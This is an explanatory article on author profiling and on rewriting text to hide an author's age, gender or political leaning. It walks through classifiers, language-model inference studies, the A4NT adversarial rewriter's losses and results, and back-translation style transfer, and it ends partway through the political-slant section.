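# Rewriting text to hide an author's demographic and political attributes while keeping its meaning

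## What does a text reveal about its author, and what would it take to hide it?

Author profiling means inferring facts about a writer from the writing alone. Forensic linguists use it on ransom notes, and marketers use it on product reviews and social media posts. The inferred facts are called *attributes*, and they are properties an author shares with many other people, such as age, gender, dialect group or political leaning. A *marker* is any feature of the text that counts as evidence for an attribute, whether a spelling, a word, a construction, a topic or a stated fact. *Attribute inference* means guessing an attribute from its markers.

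In attribute hiding, a program rewrites a text so that a reader or a machine can no longer infer a chosen attribute of its author, while trying to preserve the meaning. Reddy and Knight (2016), in *Obfuscating Gender in Social Media Writing*, knew of no earlier attempt to do this automatically. They gave several reasons for wanting it. Some women on online forums try to come across as men to avoid harassment, and people under authoritarian governments may fear for their safety. Advertisers also sort users by inferred group, and in one experiment Google showed fewer ads for high-paying jobs to users it had profiled as female.

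### What gives an attribute away

Reddy and Knight give an example of two messages that mean roughly the same thing and don't mention gender. The first is "OMG I'm sooooo excited!!!", which most classifiers would label female because of the *omg*, the stretched vowel and the run of exclamation marks. Their rewording, "dude I'm so stoked", is more likely to be labeled male.

Here is a second sentence, invented as an example: "finna see the Taylor Swift film, first time in a cinema since i left school in 98." *Finna*, a spelling of *fixing to*, is a feature of African-American English. The school date puts the author in their mid-forties. Less obviously, Taylor Swift's name is a political marker. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that language models guessed an author's party with more confidence from politically charged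 words, which included names like Taylor Swift and Tesla as well as *abortion* and *taxes*.

Some of these markers can be removed with much less loss of meaning than others. Shortening *sooooo* loses a little enthusiasm, while deleting the school date removes a claim the author is making. Many words fall somewhere between, since *basketball*, *bball* and *hoops* name the same topic but differ in style. Bamman, Eisenstein and Schnoebelen (2014), who give that example in *Gender Identity and Lexical Variation in Social Media*, doubted that anyone could cleanly separate topic from style. If they are right, a rewriter cannot simply strip the style and keep the content.

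### How a classifier learns the markers

Bamman and colleagues also built a typical *attribute classifier*, a model that takes a text and returns a probability for each value of an attribute. They collected 9.2 million tweets by 14,464 American users and labelled each user male or female from the first name, using government records of names. They then reduced each user to a list of counts: how often that person had used each of the 10,000 most frequent words, emoticons and punctuation marks. A method called logistic regression turns the counts into a probability:

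p(female) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … ))

Here x₁ is the count of the first word, w₁ is its weight, and b is a constant. A positive weight pushes the probability towards 1, and a negative weight pushes it towards 0. Training adjusts the weights to make the probabilities fit the labelled users as well as possible, so nobody has to specify in advance that *omg* is a marker. It also penalises large weights, to prevent a word that three men happened to use from determining the prediction by itself.

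The classifier was right 88.0% of the time on users it had not seen in training. This should be compared with the *chance level*, the score from guessing without reading the text. Men made up 56% of the sample, so always answering "male" would have scored 56%.

Accuracy misleads when groups differ a lot in size, so many studies report an *F1 score*, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of people assigned to a group who belong to it, and recall is the share of the group's members whom the classifier found. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which stays close to the lower of the two. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) report that their model was almost always right when it placed a user in Pakistan (precision 0.98) but found only about half of the Pakistani users (recall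 0.53), giving an F1 of 0.69.

Researchers compute a single score for an attribute by averaging the F1 scores of its groups, either equally ("macro") or by group size ("weighted"). For two groups of equal size, random guessing gives a macro F1 of about 0.5, so that score shows no signal. For Zaman and Garimella's four unequal age brackets, always guessing the largest gives a weighted F1 of only 0.23, so a score of 0.5 would show quite a lot of signal.

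### Inference without training data

A classifier like that of Bamman and colleagues needs thousands of labelled authors, and a new set for each attribute. Language models removed that requirement. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) took 520 public Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments and asked nine models, with no task-specific training, to guess eight attributes of each author. The best model, GPT-4, was right on its first guess 85.5% of the time and within its first three guesses 95.2% of the time. Its accuracy ranged from 97.8% for sex to 62.5% for income, with 86.2% for location and 78.3% for age.

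In one of their examples, a commuter complains about getting stuck "waiting for a hook turn". The comment names no city, but GPT-4 inferred Melbourne because the hook turn is a traffic manoeuvre particular to that city. Because of clues like this, deleting the obvious words helps less than one would hope. After a commercial anonymizer had blanked out every place, date, age and organisation it could detect, GPT-4 still got the location right about 55% of the time. The tool worked best where writers had stated the attribute outright. It cut accuracy by 41 points on the profiles that human labellers had found easiest, and by 8 points on the hardest.

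The study probably overstates how well the models infer personal attributes, for two reasons. Staab and colleagues drew the comments from subreddits likely to contain personal information. They also had no independent record of who the commenters were, so the 85.5% measures agreement with the careful judgements of the researchers, who read the same profiles and could also see the subreddit names.

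Zaman and Garimella avoided the second problem. In February 2026 they collected complete ChatGPT histories from 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, along with each person's age bracket, gender and country. They used Llama 3.3 70B to flag messages that explicitly stated the user's demographics, removed every flagged message, and asked the same model to guess the user's demographics from the rest.

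| Attribute | Weighted F1, always naming the largest group | Weighted F1, language model |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.51 |

Language partly explains the country figure, since a message history in Portuguese strongly suggests Brazil. The gender figure is harder to explain. For both gender and country, the typical correct classification required only the first 5% of the user's messages.

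Text that is not about politics can still reveal its author's politics. Lee and colleagues tested GPT-4o on about 2,000 Reddit users, labelled Republican or Democratic based on their popularity in a partisan forum. Using a user's comments from a single non-political forum, the model reached a macro F1 of 0.606, not far above chance. The score rose to 0.799 when the researchers pooled each user's forums and counted only the model's most confident guesses. An author who writes a lot therefore gives an attacker more evidence to choose from.

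That evidence may be only partly concentrated in a few posts. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a profiler that cites the posts behind each guess. On real Reddit histories, it was right about age and sex 84.6% of the time and typically cited about 3% of a user's posts. The cited posts alone supported a correct guess only 51.9% of the time, so a good part of the signal is presumably in the other posts, and rewriting only the cited ones may not be enough to hide these attributes. This study also used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and current models may well do better than any of these figures.

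### People who do not write like their group

These scores are averages, and Bamman and colleagues spent most of their paper on the patterns these averages hide. They had a program sort the users into clusters by vocabulary alone. Most clusters leaned heavily male or female, but several didn't fit the average pattern for their gender. Women overall used fewer dictionary words than men, but people in the most female cluster used more than men did. That cluster was 90% women and seemed to be older (its top word was *hubs*, for husband). Men overall swore more than women, but in four male-dominated clusters they swore less than the average woman. The clustering also put 1,242 men in mostly female clusters and 1,052 women in mostly male ones.

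Bamman and colleagues argue that users whose gender the classifier got wrong should not be treated as noise. These users tended to have fewer friends of their own gender. On this view, people adapt their writing to their audience, subject and chosen persona, and their writing reflects their gender only indirectly.

Language models make the same kind of mistake, often with more confidence. Zaman and Garimella's model identified only half of the women and placed none of the 59 users aged 45 or over in the right age bracket. Its explanations relied on stereotypes, treating technical questions as a sign that the user was male and current interests as a sign of youth. In a smaller experiment, reported in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six models three handwritten exam answers about happiness and asked which author was 17, which 28 and which 45. The 17-year-old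 had written the most formal one ("Happiness is a concept that has numerous interpretations"). Three of the six models attributed it to an adult in more than 80% of trials, while Claude Fable 5 got it right in 33 of 36. Lee chose the three texts because they defy age stereotypes, so the experiment can't be used to estimate an error rate, but it does show how a model may treat formal writing as a sign of age.

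A model may also guess an author's demographics when the text gives no evidence of them. *DAIQ* (Panda, Patel and colleagues, 2025) asked 18 models about the writers of neutral questions such as "What should I know before going on a cruise?" Several models, including GPT-4.1, assigned a gender, race and social class nearly every time, usually the socially dominant one. GPT-5 almost always declined.

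The only way to tell whether text gives an attribute away is to compare many guesses with the truth and with chance, because a confident guess is not proof. A program that strips "female" markers from every woman's text also won't help a woman whom classifiers already take for a man.

### The task and its three tests

The *author* has a text and an attribute to hide. The *rewriter*, nowadays a program, turns the text into a new one. The *attacker* sees only the new text and tries to infer the attribute from it. Ideally, the attacker could infer the attribute no better with the new text than without it. In symbols, P(a | x′) = P(a), meaning that the probability of each value of the attribute a, given the new text x′, equals that value's share in the population. No experiment can establish this against every possible attacker, so researchers can only report how well particular attackers did.

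In 2016 Potthast, Hagen and Stein proposed three tests for a rewritten text. It must be *safe*, meaning that the attacker fails, *sound*, meaning that it says the same as the original, and *sensible*, meaning that it is well formed and nobody suspects a disguise. Each test is easy to pass alone, since the unchanged text is sound and sensible and a blank page is safe.

The three devised these tests for the related problem of hiding *who* wrote a text. A rewrite can hide an author's identity without hiding the attributes she shares with a large group, and vice versa. It may conceal that the author is a woman but keep the habits of phrasing that identify her, or it may disguise which woman wrote the text but leave her gender clear. Identity has also become very hard to protect. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) showed in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*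 that a current model can name the author of many anonymous texts from a single sample. The three tests apply equally to attributes, with one change: the attacker in the first test tries to infer the author's group instead of her identity.

### Two older approaches

Reddy and Knight replaced words one at a time. The user picks a target gender, and the program computes how strongly each word is associated with that gender in a large labelled sample. If a word is associated more with the other gender, the program searches for substitutes that are more typical of the target gender than the original word and whose similarity to it exceeds a threshold, τ. It then picks the substitute that best fits the neighbouring words. A low τ permits looser substitutes. The table gives the results when every user tried to pass as the opposite gender.

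| Threshold τ | Twitter: words changed | Twitter: users classified as the target gender | Yelp: words changed | Yelp: users classified as the target gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 0% | 30.3% | 0% | 25.3% |
| 0.9 | 2.6% | 37.9% | 0.6% | 61.2% |
| 0.8 | 5.9% | 51.6% | 4.6% | 65.3% |
| 0.5 | 15.2% | 77.8% | 12.7% | 91.9% |

On Yelp, changing six words in a thousand raised the figure from 25% to 61%, which suggests that a word-counting classifier can be fragile. On Twitter, a τ of 0.8 reduced the classifier's performance to chance.

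The program did not always preserve meaning. It changed *friend* to *buddy*, which is fine, but it also changed *burgers* to *paninis*, *Lafayette* to *Plano*, and a reviewer's *wife* to a *husband*. Reddy and Knight recognized that this happened because the program could not distinguish words that carry the message from words that only carry the style. No one besides them judged the output. They also tested against only one weak attacker, a classifier that counted words, and assumed they knew it worked this way. A different attacker could use sentence structure, which swapping single words leaves unchanged.

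The other approach was round-trip machine translation, or *back-translation*, which translates the text into another language and back in the hope of losing the author's habits on the way. Karadzhov, Mihaylova and colleagues (2017), in *The Case for Being Average*, tried it from English through Croatian and Estonian and found that it often changed the text's meaning. A rival team had entered a similar system, which used several languages in turn, in a 2016 competition on hiding authors' identities. The organisers applied the three tests, with 44 automatic systems as attackers and human reviewers judging soundness and sensibility.

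None of the three entries passed all the tests. Karadzhov and colleagues' entry pushed features such as sentence length and punctuation towards an average, partly by inserting filler words and spelling mistakes. It hid authors best, lowering the attackers' scores by 0.10 to 0.16, but the result often read oddly. A word-substitution entry read well and kept the meaning, but lowered the scores by only 0.03 to 0.05. Round-trip translation lowered them by 0.06 to 0.12, but did poorly on both readability and keeping the meaning.

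Machine translators have improved a great deal since then, so they distort meaning less. The more serious problem is that their training still gives them no information about which attribute the author wants to hide, so they remove markers of it only by accident. A good translation should also preserve the topic and any stated facts, even when these reveal the attribute.

### The encoder-decoder network

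Neither approach had a system that could both recast a whole sentence and pick out the right things to change. The *encoder-decoder*, the kind of neural network behind modern machine translation, made it possible to recast whole sentences. The encoder turns a sentence into lists of numbers that represent its content. The decoder then writes a new sentence from those numbers, one word at a time. At each step it gives every word in its vocabulary a probability, based on the encoder's numbers and the words it has written so far. Training compares the output with a correct translation and adjusts both parts to make the correct words more probable.

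In principle, the same network could "translate" one group's style into another's within English, but it would need pairs of sentences in which, say, a teenager and a pensioner say the same thing. Reddy and Knight wanted such data but noted that hardly any exists. Their best suggestion was to pair tweets that link to the same web page. Researchers do have plenty of *unpaired data*, which consists of separate collections of texts by each group, with no matching content.

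An encoder-decoder can learn from unpaired text by reproducing each sentence it is given. This teaches it to write fluently from the encoder's numbers and to keep the content, but also to copy every *sooooo* and *finna*, because the training rewards copying. Reproduction alone doesn't remove these markers, so from 2018 researchers also trained the rewriter to fool an attribute classifier.

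## How can a classifier train a network to hide age or gender?

In *A4NT* (Adversarial Author Attribute Anonymity Neural Translation), Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018) were the first to train a rewriter in this way to hide an author's attributes. They considered it infeasible to collect paired sentences, so they used unpaired data.

When the training data is one set of sentences by teenagers and a separate set by adults, it has no correct rewordings to compare with the rewriter's output. An attribute classifier can still check whether the output looks as if an adult wrote it. The rewriter proposes a sentence, the classifier scores it, and the training procedure uses the score to adjust the rewriter.

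This arrangement is a *generative adversarial network*, or GAN, a method that researchers had mostly used to produce images. A generator network makes samples, and a discriminator network learns to tell them from real ones. In A4NT the rewriter is the generator and the attribute classifier is the discriminator.

Shetty and colleagues assumed that the author had already removed names, postcodes and other obvious identifiers, so the attacker could use only writing style. The example below is a teenager who wants to pass as an adult. The same system can also make an adult's writing pass as a teenager's, and it can hide gender.

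### The classifier and the rewriter

The classifier first replaces each word with a list of numbers, its *word vector*. It then passes the vectors one by one through an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which keeps a running summary of the sentence and updates it at every word. The last summary, joined to the average of the earlier ones, represents the whole sentence, and a final layer turns it into a probability for each group. Unlike the word-counting classifier of Bamman and colleagues, an LSTM takes word order into account, so it can respond to constructions as well as vocabulary. Training on labelled sentences minimises the *cross-entropy loss*:

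L = −log p(true group | sentence)

The loss is 0 when the classifier gives the true group a probability of 1 and grows without limit as that probability approaches 0, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses.

Shetty and colleagues learned the word vectors from their own data, which worked better than ready-made ones. General-purpose vectors would presumably place *yeh* very close to *yes*, but an age classifier has to distinguish the two words. They also gave the network whole words instead of letters, partly for speed, since the classifier has to run throughout the rewriter's training.

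The rewriter is an encoder-decoder whose encoder has the same design as the classifier's but has to learn to represent what a sentence means. Two decoders share this encoder, one writing like an adult and the other like a teenager. Shetty and colleagues first tried a single decoder with a switch for the target group, but it didn't change its vocabulary enough. Sharing the encoder takes fewer computing resources than using two separate networks, and it helps each decoder handle words that only the other group uses.

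The rewriter first learned to copy its input, so adversarial training only had to teach it when to change the text.

### Sending a gradient through a choice of words

Neural networks learn by *backpropagation*. For each of the network's internal numbers, training calculates a *gradient*, the rate at which the loss changes as that number changes, and then shifts the number in the direction that lowers the loss. In A4NT, the gradient has to pass from the classifier's score back through the rewritten sentence and into the decoder.

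The classifier's gradient can't pass back to the decoder through a sentence made of sampled words. Suppose that for the next word the decoder assigns *yeh* a probability of 0.5, *ooh* 0.3 and *alas* 0.2, and then samples *yeh*. Raising *ooh* to 0.301 will almost certainly leave *yeh* in place, so the classifier's score doesn't change and the gradient is zero. Occasionally the word does change, but then the score jumps, which gives no usable gradient either.

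Shetty, Rohrbach and colleagues (2017) had already met this problem in *Speaking the Same Language*, where they trained a GAN to write image captions. One known remedy, a form of reinforcement learning called REINFORCE, estimates the gradient from how well the sampled words score. These estimates vary a lot from one sample to the next, which can make training unstable. They also tried giving the discriminator the raw probabilities, which represent a blend of words at each position. Training failed because the discriminator could easily tell these blends from human sentences, which have exactly one word at each position. They settled on the *Gumbel-softmax*, which A4NT adopted from them.

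Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, build on an older trick for drawing a random item. Take the logarithm of each word's probability πᵢ, add a random number gᵢ from a particular distribution (the Gumbel), and choose the word with the largest sum. This picks each word exactly as often as its probability requires, and all the randomness now comes from outside the network. Choosing the largest sum is still a jump, so they replace it with a smooth function:

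yᵢ = exp((log πᵢ + gᵢ) / τ) / Σⱼ exp((log πⱼ + gⱼ) / τ)

Here yᵢ is the weight of word i, and the weights add up to 1. The *temperature* τ controls how concentrated the weights are on a single word. It is unrelated to Reddy and Knight's threshold τ.

Suppose the random numbers for *yeh*, *ooh* and *alas* are −0.2, 0.9 and 0.1. The sums are −0.89, −0.30 and −1.51, so *ooh* has the highest. With τ = 1, the three words get weights of 0.30, 0.54 and 0.16. With τ = 0.1, the weights are 0.003, 0.997 and almost nothing, so the mixture is very nearly the single word *ooh*. Either way, the weights change smoothly with the decoder's probabilities, so the gradient can pass through. It now shows, for instance, that moving weight from *yeh* to *ooh* at this point in the sentence would raise the adult score.

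Lowering the temperature makes the samples look more like real words but makes the gradients noisier, so Jang and colleagues start with a high temperature and lower it during training. They also describe a variant, which the captioning system used, that passes a real word forward and uses the smooth weights only to compute the gradient.

### Two losses that pull against each other

Call the teenager's sentence s, the rewritten sentence s′, and a real sentence by an adult r. The classifier and the rewriter minimise different losses:

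L_classifier = −log p(adult | r) − log(1 − p(adult | s′))

L_style = −log p(adult | s′)

The first term of the classifier's loss penalises it for failing to recognise sentences by real adults, which keeps it from rejecting everything. The second penalises it for classifying a rewritten sentence as an adult's. The rewriter's *style loss* is large when the classifier rates the output as unlike an adult's and close to zero when it classifies the output as an adult's. Training alternates between the two networks, with one small batch of sentences for each.

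The classifier needs to keep learning while the rewriter trains. If the classifier were fixed, the rewriter could find a single word that always raises the adult score, such as *alas*, and put it in every sentence. In adversarial training, the classifier learns to associate *alas* with the rewriter, so adding the word stops working after a while. The rewriter then has to make its sentences resemble adult writing more generally.

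In theory, this contest ends when the rewriter's sentences have the same distribution as real adult sentences. That would change more than the author asked for, because adults also write about different things from teenagers, and a perfect imitation would copy their topics as well as their spelling. The style loss doesn't distinguish topic from spelling.

### Keeping the meaning

The style loss also has no term that connects s′ to s. A rewriter could turn each teenage sentence into an unrelated adult sentence and still score perfectly, as long as its output was varied enough. Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017) had the same problem in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* when they tried to turn horses into zebras in photographs without matching pairs. They found that the adversarial loss alone left the task "highly under-constrained", so they trained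 a second network to turn zebras back into horses and required that a horse turned into a zebra and back look like the original horse.

For images, one can compare the original and the reconstruction pixel by pixel. That doesn't work for sentences. If the reconstruction has one extra word at the start, every later word is in the wrong position, and a position-by-position comparison would count nearly all of them as errors. Shetty and colleagues therefore never generate the reconstruction. They give the rewritten sentence to the decoder for the opposite direction and compute how likely it would be to write the original, word by word:

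L_sem = −log Pr(s | s′) = −Σₜ log p(wₜ | s′)

Here wₜ is the t-th word of the original sentence. This *reconstruction loss* penalizes the rewriter for losing information. If s′ no longer mentions rain, the return decoder is unlikely to give *raining* a high probability, so the loss goes up.

A sentence can be recoverable from its rewrite even if the rewrite changed its meaning, though. If the rewriter always turned *wife* into *crush* and the return decoder always turned it back, the loss would stay low even though the message had changed. A4NT did learn this swap, along with *school* for *work*.

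They also tried an alternative that compares meanings more directly. A *sentence embedding* is a list of numbers that a separate network, F, computes for a sentence, with similar numbers for sentences of similar meaning. The loss adds up the differences:

L_sem = Σ |F(s) − F(s′)|

In principle this allows free paraphrase, since a good embedding would hardly change when *lots* becomes *a great deal*. But it can only be as good as F. The blogs had no labels for similarity of meaning, so Shetty and colleagues had to use an embedding network that others had trained on different sentences.

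### Keeping the grammar

A rewriter can satisfy both kinds of loss with broken English. It needs some adult-sounding words and enough of the original words to make reconstruction possible, and nothing so far puts them in a sensible order. Shetty and colleagues added a third loss, based on a language model M trained only on the target group's text:

L_lang = −log M(s′)

M gives a high probability to sentences that resemble what adults write, so garbled sentences increase the loss. Any language model gives ordinary phrases a higher probability than unusual ones, so this loss also pushes the rewriter towards common wording, whether or not the unusual wording revealed the author's age.

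The rewriter minimises the weighted sum of the three:

L_total = w₁ L_style + w₂ L_sem + w₃ L_lang

Shetty and colleagues chose weights that made the three terms about equal at the start of training. They report that the exact values mattered little.

### The losses at work on one sentence

One test sentence was "and yeh... it's raining lots now". A classifier gave it a teen score of 0.97. The rewriter changed *yeh* to *ooh*, and the score fell to 0.23.

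If the adult probability is one minus the teen score, the style loss falls from −log 0.03 ≈ 3.5 to −log 0.77 ≈ 0.26. These losses are illustrative, because the two scores came from a different classifier than the one used to train the rewriter.

The next table adds a reconstruction loss, using invented numbers. In this example, the return decoder gives a probability of 0.9 to each original word that the output keeps, 0.4 to *yeh* when the output has *ooh* instead, and 0.01 to each original word when the output is about something else. The table leaves out the language loss and weights the other two losses equally.

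| Output | Adult probability | Style loss | Reconstruction loss | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged sentence | 0.03 | 3.51 | 0.63 | 4.14 |
| *yeh* becomes *ooh* | 0.77 | 0.26 | 1.44 | 1.70 |
| "the meeting ran late again" | 0.95 | 0.05 | 27.63 | 27.68 |

The one-word edit has the lowest sum. The unrelated sentence passes best as an adult's, but its reconstruction loss is too high. If the reconstruction loss counted five times as much, the unchanged sentence would have the lowest sum, at 6.67 compared with 7.48 for the edit, and training would not push the rewriter to hide anything. The relative weight of the losses therefore determines how much meaning the rewriter will sacrifice to hide the author's age.

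### The data

For age and gender, A4NT used *The Blog Authorship Corpus*, which Schler, Koppel and colleagues (2006) gathered from blogger.com in August 2004. It contains more than 140 million words by 19,320 bloggers who had stated their own age and gender. It has equal numbers of male and female bloggers in each of three age bands: 13–17, 23–27 and 33–47. Shetty and colleagues give slightly different age limits, and they compared the teenagers with the two adult bands combined.

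Nobody in the corpus is between 18 and 22, which makes the age groups easier to tell apart than in reality. The slang also dates from 2004. And because Shetty and colleagues replaced every number with a placeholder, the experiment doesn't test how the system would handle a writer who mentions leaving school in '98.

They also collected 372 speeches by Barack Obama and Donald Trump, and replaced the names of people and organisations with labels. Because there is only one speaker on each side, this tests hiding a person's identity rather than a shared attribute. They included the speeches to see how far imitation could go when two styles are very different.

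The classifiers did much better on whole documents than on single sentences. For gender, the F1 score was 0.52 on sentences, about the same as chance, but 0.75 on all of a blogger's posts together. To classify a document, Shetty and colleagues add up the log-probabilities of its sentences, so weak evidence accumulates. Ten sentences that each give a 0.55 probability that the author is a teenager give 0.88 when combined, and the average blogger in the corpus wrote about 175 sentences. A rewriter that leaves slight evidence of an attribute in every sentence will therefore fail to hide it in a long document. The main results therefore use document scores, computed after the system has rewritten every sentence.

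### Measuring what is left of the text

Shetty and colleagues used METEOR to compare each rewritten sentence with the original and check how much of the text was kept. METEOR gives a score between 0 and 1, and researchers designed it to compare a machine's translation with a human's.

Denkowski and Lavie (2014), in *Meteor Universal*, explain how it works. A program matches up the words of the two sentences. In English, identical words get full credit, synonyms get 0.8, and words with the same stem or phrases from a list of paraphrases get 0.6. Content words count three times as much as function words such as *the*. From the matches the program computes precision P (the share of the new sentence that has a match) and recall R (the share of the original that has one). With the settings for English, the score is:

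F = P × R / (0.85 P + 0.15 R)

METEOR = F × (1 − 0.6 × (chunks / matches)^0.2)

The first line gives recall much more weight, so dropping words lowers the score more than adding them. The second line applies a penalty for broken order. A chunk is a run of matched words that are adjacent and in the same order in both sentences. For a given number of matches, more chunks mean a bigger penalty.

When *yeh* becomes *ooh*, five of the six words match, in two chunks. If all words count equally, F is 0.83 and the METEOR score is only about 0.42. An unchanged sentence scores 1.0. A system's average therefore depends a lot on how many sentences it leaves unchanged, and a METEOR of 0.69 doesn't mean that 69% of the meaning survived.

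METEOR also only roughly approximates human judgment. Denkowski and Lavie compared its rankings of single English sentences with those of human judges and found a correlation of 0.21, where 1 is perfect agreement. BLEU, an older and widely used measure, reached 0.12. METEOR is more reliable when averaged over many sentences, but because it counts matching words, it can give a high score to a rewrite that keeps nearly all of a sentence's words and reverses its meaning.

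For comparison, Shetty and colleagues mention that the best paraphrasing systems of the time scored 0.35 to 0.40. This comparison favors A4NT, because its output is scored against its own input and gets credit for every copied word. Researchers normally score a paraphrase against one that a person wrote, which already differs from the input.

### What A4NT achieved

The attackers in the main test had the same design as the classifier used to train A4NT, but Shetty and colleagues trained them separately on real text. F1 is the document-level score, and a lower F1 means the attribute is better hidden.

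| | Age: F1 | Age: METEOR | Gender: F1 | Gender: METEOR | Speeches: F1 | Speeches: METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.54 | – | 0.50 | – | 0.61 | – |
| Original text | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Copying network, no adversarial training | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| A4NT, embedding loss | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| A4NT, reconstruction loss | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
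| A4NT, reconstruction and language losses | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.79 | 0.00 | 0.29 |

Comparing the full A4NT network with a copying network shows what the style loss contributes. Shetty and colleagues trained the copying network only to reproduce one group's sentences, then gave it sentences by the other group. It changed a fair amount of text, with METEOR scores of 0.77 and 0.78 on the blogs, but the attacker's F1 for age fell by just 0.03 because the network had no information about which words revealed the author's age. For gender, full A4NT brought F1 down to 0.39, compared with 0.61 for the copying network. Both changed about the same amount of text, so A4NT's lower F1 must come from better-chosen changes.

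In the age columns, the three versions of A4NT show a *privacy-utility trade-off*. The version with the embedding loss has the lowest F1 (0.08), but it also damages the text most (METEOR 0.40). Replacing that loss with reconstruction raises F1 to 0.20 and METEOR to 0.57, and adding the language loss raises them to 0.32 and 0.69. All three F1 scores are far below random guessing, but this adds no privacy, because an attacker who suspects the rewriting can reverse the guesses. The version that keeps the most text is therefore clearly the best of the three for age, though it probably still changed more than it needed to.

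In the gender columns, by contrast, the embedding loss and the full combination both reach an F1 of 0.39, but their METEOR scores are 0.53 and 0.79 respectively. The embedding loss is therefore worse here, since it damages the text more without hiding gender any better. This may be partly because the borrowed embedding network is poorly suited to teenage blog slang. METEOR may also favour the reconstruction loss somewhat, since that loss rewards keeping the original words and METEOR counts them. But human judges also found that the full combination kept the meaning best of the three.

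Gender was also easier to hide. The classifier could hardly detect it in single sentences to begin with, so small changes were enough to alter its prediction for a whole document.

On the speeches, every version of A4NT brought the attacker's F1 down to zero, its best result by that measure, but kept little of the text, with METEOR scores below 0.3. Even the copying network, which had no adversarial training, got F1 down to 0.12. It had only 65,000 sentences to learn from, compared with 3.4 million for the blogs, so it could not reproduce a speech by the other politician and produced something closer to the speeches it was trained on. Shetty and colleagues suggest that the classifier was too strong on this small and distinctive dataset, so the rewriter had to make drastic changes to fool it.

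A user can adjust the trade-off between privacy and meaning without retraining the network, because the decoder draws its words at random and can produce several versions of the same sentence. Shetty and colleagues drew five versions of each test sentence and picked the one with the highest METEOR score, the one with the lowest, or one at random. With the full combination of losses, these choices covered a wide range of privacy levels while METEOR stayed above 0.5. With the embedding loss, the five versions differed little, so a user would have had less choice.

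The results also varied widely between sentences, which the averages don't show. When the classifier had little confidence in its guess of the author's age, A4NT tended to leave the sentence nearly unchanged. It made more changes when the classifier's confidence was higher. Rewriting therefore loses more meaning when an author's writing is typical of their age group. In a small fraction of sentences, it made the true age group easier to guess.

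### What it learned to change

A4NT had no list of slang to work from. These are some of the changes it made to hide age, with the classifier's score for the author's true age group.

| Direction | Original | Change | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teen to adult | "yeh, it's just goin ok here too!" | *yeh* → *alas* | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Teen to adult | "wad a nice day.." | *wad* → *definitely* | 0.99 | 0.19 |
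| Teen to adult | "i don't know y i even went into dis relationship" | *y* → *why*, *dis* → *another* | 0.92 | 0.33 |
| Teen to adult | "i have nuthing else to say about this horrid day." | *nuthing* → *ofcourse*, *horrid* → *accountable* | 0.79 | 0.08 |
| Adult to teen | "funnily enough, i don't care all that much." | *funnily enough* → *haha besides* | 0.58 | 0.05 |
| Adult to teen | "ok, think i really will go to bed now." | *think* → *relized* | 0.79 | 0.08 |

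The system chooses replacements by context, changing *yeh* to *ooh* in the sentence about the rain and to *alas* here. A fixed slang dictionary could not do that, and it would also be poorly suited to the many ways teenagers spelled *what* and *whatever*. In the last example, the system inserted a misspelling it had learned from the teenagers' blogs.

Some of the changes satisfy the losses but make the sentence worse. The network opens a cheerful message with the gloomy *Alas* and leaves *goin* unchanged, presumably because one adult-sounding word had already lowered the teen score enough. "I have ofcourse else to say about this accountable day" is nonsense, yet it has the second-lowest teen score that Shetty and colleagues print for a teenager's rewritten sentence. The classifier measures only resemblance to adult writing, and the other two losses were evidently too weak here to prevent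 the damage.

### Comparison with the older approaches

Shetty and colleagues also ran Karadzhov and colleagues' averaging system on the age task. Against a classifier that had played no part in A4NT's training, the averaging system lowered F1 from 0.84 to 0.77, with a METEOR of 0.55. A4NT lowered F1 to 0.44, with a METEOR of 0.69, so it hid age better and also kept more of the meaning.

The A4NT paper also tested round-trip translation by running 745 test sentences through Google Translate, by way of German, French and up to three more languages. The most effective chain lowered the classifier's F1 score only from 0.90 to 0.81, and it kept less of the wording than any version of A4NT. Google Translate reworded sentences whether or not they revealed anything about the author.

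## How can translation be used to change a text's political slant?

Google Translate hid little in Shetty and colleagues' tests because it had no information about what to hide. In *Style Transfer Through Back-Translation*, Prabhumoye, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2018) built a translation system that has this information. They kept the English-to-French step but replaced the decoder that translates back into ordinary English with two decoders, each trained to write like one group of authors. Rewriting a text in another style while keeping its content is called *style transfer*.

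They tested the system on changing the apparent gender of Yelp reviewers and on a task they introduced, changing the political slant of a comment. The new comment should keep the commenter's intent, such as thanking a representative, but make a classifier predict the wrong party.

### What translation does to an author's markers

The idea came from a study of gender. In *Personalized Machine Translation*, Rabinovich, Mirkin and colleagues (2016) tested how well classifiers could tell men's speeches from women's before and after machine translation, using speeches from the European Parliament and TED talks. The classifiers worked on chunks of about 1,000 words and used only function words and sequences of parts of speech, which excluded most information about topic. Random guessing would be right half the time.

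| Speeches | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on machine translations |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament, English into French | 77.3% | 60.1% |
| Parliament, French into English | 81.4% | 77.6% |
| Parliament, English into German | 77.1% | 63.9% |
| Parliament, German into English | 76.1% | 69.6% |
| TED, English into French | 80.4% | 70.7% |

Translation weakened the signal every time, by 4 to 17 points. The loss was smallest from French into English, the second translation step in Prabhumoye and colleagues' method. Some markers carried over. For example, *je* was a sign of a male speaker in the French originals, and *I* became one in the English translations. Nobody in this study translated a text into another language and back, or tested political leaning.

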